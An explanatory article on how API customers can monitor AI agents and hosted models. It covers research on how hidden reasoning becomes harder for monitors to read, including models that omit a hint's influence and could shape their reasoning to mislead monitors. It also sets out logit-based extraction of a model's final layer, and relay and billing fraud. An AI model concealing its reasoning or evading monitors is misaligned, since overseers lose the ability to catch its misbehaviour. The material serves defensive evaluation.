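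The shop could also ask the agent afterwards whether the customer's job had mattered. Guan and colleagues asked four OpenAI models such follow-up questions, which substantially improved monitoring in many of the tests. But most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the questions produced. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, which is all an API customer would get. OpenAI concludes that the models aren't forthcoming in what they tell users.

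### How far the reasoning can be trusted

Losing access to raw reasoning would matter less if the reasoning were unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, but the study made it hard to treat reasoning as a faithful record of the model's computation.

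Guan and colleagues argue that, for most practical purposes, a model's reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for monitoring. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict what the model does. Reasoning that leaves out half of what happened may still reveal a plan to cheat.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows with three open-weight models that written reasoning can be faithful or monitorable without being both. In one experiment, a model looked for security holes in code. A probe identified a direction in its activations associated with the written step "this code has a vulnerability". Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which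 is modest evidence that the written step influenced the answer. But a panel of language models that read the reasoning couldn't reliably tell good analyses from bad ones.

In the other experiment, the prompts contained hints from an authority, much like those in Anthropic's study. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, although seven kinds of internal analysis found no compact mechanism behind the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so in this case the reasoning added nothing beyond the output.

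The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called monitoring a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and warned that reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring from one model to the next.

 

OpenAI's first measurements were reassuring. Across two of its large training runs, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra scored worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

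| What the monitor receives | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows when Astra reasons for longer |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything | Generally lower |

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is often shorter, omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and is more often empty or nearly empty. AISI also tested how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning, which would leave a monitor no reasoning to read. It estimated that Astra could solve maths problems this way with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

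The medical test with the patient's own diagnosis is the most interesting case for API customers because the visible text had become more informative while the hidden text had become less so. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning often gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

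Astra's higher action-only score is only partly good news. On one test, the difference came from two runs in which the monitor misread what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. On another, Astra carried out a forbidden side task more clumsily than the older model. Even for Astra, a monitor that can read the reasoning does substantially better on average than one limited to actions.

A model that can control how it writes its reasoning could also mislead its monitors. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated the models' lack of control as a reason to trust the text. But among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This removes one reason to think Astra couldn't mislead its monitors, though it doesn't prove that Astra does so in ordinary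 use.

OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater ability, and says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, argues that the drop is too large for that explanation and notes that the losses were concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count as evidence against the model. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote on X that reasoning-based monitoring has "no good substitute now", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports. He has also said that monitors given both the reasoning and the actions still work reliably.

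The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that made reasoning more useful to monitors on three safety benchmarks. Only someone who can train the model can do this, so customers of a closed model depend on its owner to do it.

For now, the drop weakens the case for relying on the model's owner to monitor agents. OpenAI's monitor for customers' agents reads the reasoning, but that probably gives it less of an advantage with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol over a customer's own monitor that sees only actions.

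### Reading summaries instead

A reasoning summary might recover part of what the customer is missing, but there is little direct evidence on how much. Li and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that summarising can remove hesitation, changes of mind and self-corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

In the closest experiment, an August 2026 study, Algaba and colleagues compared how well readers could predict whether an answer was correct when they saw more or less of the model's reasoning. The benefit of summaries and full reasoning varied greatly with the reader's ability and whether the reader could also see the prompt. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cautions that such readers may partly be judging how hard the question looks. Predicting a wrong answer is also a different task from catching an agent that misuses its access.

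People don't seem to gain much from summaries either. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 participants ten reasoning problems like those on the American law-school admission test. Participants who saw a summary of the model's reasoning with its answer did no better than those who saw only the answer. However, they were solving the problems rather than supervising the model.

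A more basic problem is that the summaries are often missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on European human-rights cases. Depending on the prompt, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, although the models used thousands of paid reasoning tokens. The researchers decided not to grade the summaries. When AISI tested Astra through the user API, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs. AISI warned that this could undermine its plan to use them for monitoring.

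If 80% of summaries are missing and the gaps are spread evenly, a monitor can catch at most 20% of the problems that would show up only in a summary. The gaps may not be even, so customers should record whether each summary arrived. They should treat a missing summary as missing evidence, because an empty field looks the same whether the model behaved well or badly.

### Finding the step that went wrong

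Two benchmarks from 2025 gave discouraging first results on finding where a failed run went wrong. Who&When contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method named the agent responsible 53.5% of the time, but found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. TRAIL contains 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model scored 11% at identifying both the location and the type of error.

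The models in those tests are well over a year old, and current ones are much better at reading long documents, so the scores are weak evidence of what a good monitor can do now. An operator could get a more relevant figure by taking 50 of its own failed runs, having an engineer mark the faulty step in each, and counting how often a current model picks the same step.

Detecting an error and locating it are separate skills. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests both by giving monitors fixed pieces of reasoning and asking whether there is an error and where the first one occurs. In the cases it uses, a monitor that checked only the conclusion would find nothing wrong. A check on an agent's final action can miss errors in the same way. For example, a refund agent might pay the right amount after looking up the wrong customer's record.

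Having all the relevant text doesn't guarantee a good judgement. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer for each security analysis, and had the panel label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On one model's analyses, the panel matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling everything "correct" would have matched 53%. Across the analyses from all three models studied, the panel labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

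The panel unanimously accepted one analysis claiming that a hidden null character would make a program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen in the way the analysis described. When the researchers required quoted evidence for every claim, the panel labelled almost nothing correct. The panel's models, gpt-5.4, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1, weren't the best available by then, and a stronger panel might do better. Two human experts agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the cases were hard.

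The refund run shows why people may disagree about the faulty step. A reviewer might choose the second refund call, where the money was lost. An engineer might choose the timeout, because the harness reported it misleadingly, or blame the missing idempotency key, which isn't a step in the trace. Before measuring a monitor's accuracy, the shop has to decide which of these the monitor should find.

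### Why most alerts can be wrong

The arithmetic for OpenAI's alerts also applies to a monitor that the shop runs itself. Suppose an excellent one catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, then out of 100,000 runs:

- 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are good, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

That makes 1,094 alerts, of which 95, or about 9%, are real. The monitor's g-mean² is still 0.94, because that score is designed not to depend on how rare the bad runs are. In discussing their metric, Guan and colleagues also point out that the share of correct alerts falls as bad runs become rarer, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same.

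The table shows how the share of real alerts changes, always for a monitor that catches 95% of bad runs:

| Bad runs | 1% of good runs flagged | 0.1% of good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

Catching more bad runs barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. If a monitor caught every bad run but still flagged 1% of good runs, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms matters far more, and reading raw reasoning can add false alarms as well as catch more bad runs. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that language models that read reasoning often flagged harmless reasoning as a problem. In OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's honest runs looked suspicious because the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it.

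False alarms can be much rarer than 1% if the monitor flags only serious cases. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Even if all 34 flags were wrong, the false-alarm rate for serious cases would be only about 0.063%. The same monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks for milder problems, which would be far too many for people to check. The flags came from a simulation and weren't confirmed as incidents, so they don't show how often Astra misbehaves.

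Reviewing the shop's 1,094 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 182 hours. Reviewers who find nothing in ten out of eleven alerts may also start to skim. A second monitor could filter the alerts first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 90 real alerts and 10 false ones. But two language models reading the same trace will probably make many of the same mistakes.

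Finding out what the monitor misses is even harder. Only 5 of the 98,906 runs it didn't flag are bad, so reading 1,000 of them at random would give about a 5% chance of finding even one. The shop has to create test runs with known faults and count how many the monitor flags. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of its test data and the code for its metric, described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan et al., 2026), so customers can also try a monitor on those cases, though a good score wouldn't guarantee that it works well on refunds.

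Rules that check the ledger directly avoid most of this trouble. Checking that refunds under an approval don't exceed the approved amount requires no judgement about what the agent meant. If this rule catches only 60 of the 100 bad runs but never fires on a good one, the shop gets 60 real alerts, each pointing to the ledger entry that broke the rule. In practice the rule will sometimes misfire, for example when a manager agrees to a larger refund by phone and forgets to update the approval. Even that alert is useful, because it lets the shop correct the record.

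It therefore makes sense to run the rules on every transaction and use the monitor only for what the rules can't express. People should review the monitor's alerts in order of how much harm each run could have done, starting with runs that moved money or changed data. A state check is also a better way to verify an alert than another language model, because it uses different evidence.

No ledger rule would catch the agent that favours journalists, because the shop might have approved any one of its payments itself. The bias appears only when the shop compares many runs.

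## What token probabilities, token counts and repeated sampling can show

Across many runs, customers can also compare token probabilities (if the API returns them), the number of tokens used, and how often the model does the same thing when given the same input. These measurements help them decide when to distrust an answer or suspect that the model has changed. Two groups of researchers showed in 2024 that token probabilities can also expose part of the model.

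### What logits reveal about the last layer

A model's last step multiplies its final vector *h* by the unembedding matrix *W*:

logits = W·h

In Llama-3.1-8B this turns 4,096 numbers into 128,256 logits, so the logits can't vary freely. A tiny model might have two numbers in *h*, four tokens in its vocabulary, and (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the rows of *W*. Whatever the prompt, its third logit is the sum of the first two and its fourth is their difference. Someone who saw only the logits would notice this after a few prompts and could conclude that *h* has two numbers.

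The same reasoning works for a large model. An outsider sends *n* prompts and puts the resulting lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then

Q = W·H, so rank(Q) ≤ width of the model

where *H* contains the final vectors and the rank is the number of columns that aren't combinations of the others. The rank grows with each new prompt until it reaches the width, and then it stops. Rounding errors blur this limit, so in practice the outsider computes the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for the point where they fall almost to zero. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open models and were off by at most one in five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model really uses only 757 of its dimensions.

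The calculation also produces the final layer's weight matrix *W*, but only as *W*·*G*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix. Logits can't fully determine *G*, because multiplying *W* by *G* and *h* by the inverse of *G* leaves every logit unchanged.

No commercial API returned complete lists of logits, but some returned the top five logprobs and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which is handy for blocking unwanted words. A large bias *B* pushes any token *i* into the top five, and its logit relative to the usual top token is then

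logit of i − logit of top token = logprob of i − logprob of top token − B

By repeating this for four tokens at a time, an outsider can fill in the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the numbers and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) developed the same method independently and published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their singular values dropped at around 4,600, but they guessed a width of 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty replies would inflate the count.

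OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logprobs alone would not stop it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token ranks first, then calculate its logit from the bias required. Finlayson and colleagues said that removing users' ability to set biases would stop it, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it.

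The leak exposed only the last layer, the unembedding matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, that matrix contains about 525 million numbers, some 7% of the weights. An outsider who had W·G and a full list of logits could also solve for the final vector in unknown coordinates. That would be enough to train a linear probe, since training finds whatever weights fit those coordinates. But Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, even once the last layer is known, each further list of logits would take about 800 requests on a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. The earlier layers stay hidden because the operations between them aren't linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. The attack also gives no way to change an activation, so patching and steering remain impossible.

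Even a short list of logits can contain information beyond the answer. *What do your logits know?* reports that probes trained on only the top 20 logits could predict, better than chance, attributes that the prompt hadn't asked about. Sometimes 100 examples were enough. This is a good reason for an owner to be careful with logprobs. Like other probes, though, these can't show whether the model uses the information.

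### Logprobs as a measure of confidence

Most customers who want logprobs aren't trying to extract a layer. They want to know when to doubt an answer.

Suppose the shop uses a model to label complaints as "damaged" or "late", and the model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.9. If the model is calibrated, about 90% of the labels it gives with that probability are right. The shop can test this on old complaints whose correct labels it knows. If only 150 of 200 labels with a probability near 0.9 were correct, the shop should treat 0.9 as 0.75 and send more of those complaints to a person. It shouldn't assume the raw probabilities are accurate. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after its initial training, but matched it much less closely after the further training that made it an assistant.

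Logprobs are harder to use for longer answers because they measure the probability of particular words. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.12, even if every alternative wording would have meant the same thing.

Reasoning makes a label's logprob a poor measure of the model's confidence. Once a model has written "so the parcel was damaged" in its reasoning, the label "damaged" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning could easily have gone the other way. The logprob then measures how well the label fits the reasoning. Turning reasoning off avoids this, but the logprob then measures the model's confidence without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models don't provide logprobs.

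### Asking again and counting the meanings

A customer without logprobs can send the same request several times and see how much the answers differ. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a way to measure this. A language model sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that different wordings of the same claim don't count as disagreement. One version of the method needs only the share *p* of answers in each group:

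semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The shop could apply this to the moment after the timeout. It would resend the recorded conversation ten times and collect the agent's next step without carrying it out. Say that seven replies request the refund again, two ask to check the ledger and one asks the employee what to do. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

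Ten replies with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), and ten replies with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

In this case the counts are more useful than the entropy. Seven of the ten replies repeated the refund, so the mistake wasn't a fluke. If all ten had repeated it, the entropy would have been zero even though the agent was wrong every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, so it can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

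Ten replies also give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate of repeated refunds were 70%, a sample of ten replies would contain between four and nine repeated refunds about 96% of the time.

Repeated sampling works even on models that fix the sampling settings, because their replies vary at the default setting. But the customer can't change the temperature, so a result from GPT-6 Astra isn't comparable with one from a model at a different temperature. Cost may be the larger obstacle. Ten replies with 30,000 hidden reasoning tokens each would cost about $12 on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is acceptable for investigating an incident but too much for checking every refund.

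Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries*, get a signal from the model in another way. After the model answers, they ask it a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about its answer, such as whether it is confident, and record

z = probability of "yes", given the question, the answer and the follow-up

for each one. A simple linear classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers go with wrong answers. This is much like a linear probe, with replies to questions in place of activations.

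If the API returns no probabilities, the customer can ask each follow-up question several times and use the share of "yes" replies instead. With 20 repeats and a true probability of 0.7, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. Ten follow-up questions would then take 200 extra requests per answer, compared with ten if the API returned logprobs. The classifier can predict that an answer is probably wrong, but it may only have learned which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, and it doesn't show what went wrong inside the model.

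### Noticing that the model has changed

A hosted model can change without warning, sometimes before its owner knows. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and made some of Claude's replies worse. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

The obvious check is to run the agent on a fixed set of test tasks and watch the pass rate. This takes more runs than most teams expect. The number needed for each version is roughly

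n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90% to 84%,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1344) / 0.0036 ≈ 490

A team that runs 50 tests after each update would usually miss such a fall, even though it raises the failure rate by more than half. Detecting a fall to 70% would take only about 60 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 89% would take about 14,700. At 30,000 reasoning tokens a run, the hidden reasoning alone for 490 runs on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost nearly $600.

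Pass rates need so many runs because each run is reduced to a single yes or no. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. They collect answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the API, count the positions at which two answers have the same token (or character), and compute

distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

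If both sets of answers come from the same model, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than $1. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed using quantization, so either quantization didn't affect the tested models or the tests didn't detect it. The paper discloses that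 co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Outsiders don't have a closed model's original weights, so a customer can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change but can't show that the model was originally the one advertised.

### Cheaper checks and what they require

Where an API returns logprobs, a much cheaper check is possible. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token with its logprobs. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because requests share hardware with other customers' traffic, so the researchers average several replies and compute

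S = average over tokens of |mean logprob now − mean logprob before|

To see whether *S* is unusually large, the method shuffles the old and new replies together many times and recomputes *S* each time. On altered versions of five small open models, it could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. Its overall AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing.

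They also followed 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes; two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The method was already limited in 2025, when only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the logprobs it needs.

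Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a successor, B3IT, for APIs that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose both tokens have a logit of 5, and a small update raises one of them to 5.02. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the logit difference is multiplied by 100, and the split becomes 88–12. At still lower temperatures, the model returns the token with the higher logit practically every time.

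To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a model twice the size.

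B3IT needs the lowest temperature and a visible first token. It failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight models, because the first token was part of that reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and the recent Claude models meet neither condition. A customer of GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna could turn reasoning off and try either method. Turning it off matters less for detecting an update to the weights than for measuring confidence, since an update should probably show up with or without reasoning.

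*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. The test needs neither logprobs nor a low temperature. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random, a model gives some answers more often than others, and these common answers differ from model to model. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and use a chi-squared test on each question to compare the answers with 1,000 stored ones from the official API. They then combine the five results so that one strong difference can count even if the other questions show none.

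The study covers 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers swapped one model for another, the results were almost always clearly different from those of an honest relay. For the four models on which they varied the number of questions, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of those four cost $0.003 to $0.048.

That success rate is for detecting that one model has been replaced with another, which is much easier than detecting a small update. The test can also raise an alarm when only the settings have changed. For some models, even a minor change such as a neutral system prompt often triggered one. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time under larger changes, such as a persona in the system prompt.

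The table compares the methods. The yearly costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, without hidden reasoning. The AUCs come from two slightly different sets of altered models.

| Method | What it needs | Reported detection | Cost | Usable on GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the customer's own tasks | A way to grade each run | 80% power for a fall from 90% to 84%, with 490 runs per version | Depends on the task | Yes |
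| Model equality testing | Repeated text answers | AUC 0.670 | $146 a year | Yes, at the default settings |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year | No |
| B3IT | Lowest temperature and a visible first token | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year | No |
| Favourite numbers, letters and colours | 250 short answers | Over 99.5% correct on whole-model swaps, for four models | Up to $0.048 per audit | Probably, but untested |

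A relay can make substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test requests this requires:

requests = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of the substitute's replies reveals the switch, and δ is the acceptable risk of seeing no such reply. If the relay diverts 10% of requests, a fifth of the substitute's replies reveal the switch and the customer accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the customer needs to send about 150 requests. The same paper finds that the chance of detecting reduced precision depends on the prompt and the model, so *q* may be close to zero for some substitutions.

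### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these tests shows that the outputs differ, but not why. The owner may have retrained the model, moved it to different hardware, or edited a hidden system prompt. Finlayson and colleagues could have narrowed down the cause with complete lists of logits. If the logits changed but still lay in the space that the old final layer could produce, the owner had probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space had changed, the final layer was different. The restrictions that protect the final layer from extraction also make this diagnosis impractical.

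The most sensitive tests can also detect changes that don't matter to the customer. One step of fine-tuning shifts the logprobs after "x", but it may have no effect on refunds. A cheap test is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to run the 490 tasks. The customer also has to set a strict threshold, because an hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

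Passing a test doesn't prove much either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial "shadow" APIs, used model equality testing as a second check and found that answers from one provider's GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones. The paper warns that a pass wouldn't have proved the service honest, because the test covers only the prompts it uses. A dishonest relay operator could also recognise a well-known test and send those requests to the real model.

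The customer may also have to search for new border inputs after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending the same ordinary prompts to every endpoint and comparing the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A customer could do the same with its own typical requests, which would be harder for a relay to recognise as tests.

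### Jumps in tokens, latency and cost

Token counts are the only measure of hidden reasoning that customers of every current flagship model receive in some form. They are most useful for finding runs to examine more closely.

The refund agent normally calls the model twice, once to request the refund and once to write its final message. In the faulty run it called the model three times. An alert on runs with an extra call would have flagged this run, but also harmless runs in which the agent asked a sensible question. A run might use ten times the usual number of reasoning tokens because the model found the case difficult, got stuck in a loop, followed instructions on a web page that it shouldn't have, or had to redo earlier reasoning that the API dropped. The token count doesn't distinguish these causes, so somebody has to read the trace.

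A fixed set of test prompts helps to find out why the average number of reasoning tokens has risen across many runs. If reasoning tokens rise on live traffic but not on the test prompts, the customer's traffic has probably changed. If they rise on the test prompts too, and the harness still sends the same settings, the change is probably on the owner's side. Higher latency with steady token counts suggests a busy server, a slow network or a slow tool. Reasoning length can vary a lot between identical requests, so it is better to compare medians over many runs.

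Cost combines all of this with prices and caching, so it is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. A bill can double because the agent retried failed calls, or because a small edit near the top of the system prompt stopped the API from reusing cached input.

These checks work on GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models because they don't require logprobs or sampling settings. They are reliable only if the owner reports the counts correctly.

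### Can anyone verify the hidden tokens?

A provider that charges customers for text they can't see could overstate its length. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this naive inflation and distinguishes it from adaptive inflation, in which the provider pads the reasoning with irrelevant text. Padding would be hard to prove even if customers could read the reasoning, because models also ramble when the provider is honest.

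Customers can attempt a rough check of billed reasoning tokens themselves. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. It reports low relative error on maths, coding, medical and general reasoning tasks. This might expose a provider that doubled every bill. It would be less convincing for a single expensive request, since a model may use many more reasoning tokens on one problem than on another that looks similar. A predictor trained on one model could also make accurate bills for a new model look fraudulent if the new model reasons at greater length.

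*CoIn* (2025) proposes a stronger check, which requires the provider's cooperation and a trusted outside auditor. The provider turns the hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and combines them in a hash tree, a structure whose top value changes if any entry is altered. The auditor uses the tree to check the count and compares fingerprints to judge whether the reasoning is relevant to the question and answer. In the researchers' tests, this detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

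A year later, *Token Inflation* (2026) showed how to get around it. A dishonest provider can build the tree from reused or invented reasoning that looks plausible, and the auditor will confirm the count. The undetected inflation averaged 1,469%, which would raise the bill for $1.20 of reasoning to almost $19. The same study also defeated an auditor that accumulates statistical evidence over many bills. Overstating some counts and understating others raised the total by 51%, even though the full reasoning was visible.

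These results show what a dishonest provider could do, and they aren't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does it. Large companies have more to lose from fraud than an anonymous relay does. But better statistics can't prevent the attacks, because the provider produces the evidence the auditor examines. *Token Inflation* concludes that independent verification would need trusted execution, in which secure hardware certifies which program ran and ties the token count to it.

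A customer can't add token-count verification from outside. If the model's owner offered it, the shop would know that it had paid for the right number of tokens, but a verified count of 30,000 would still not explain why the agent sent the second refund.
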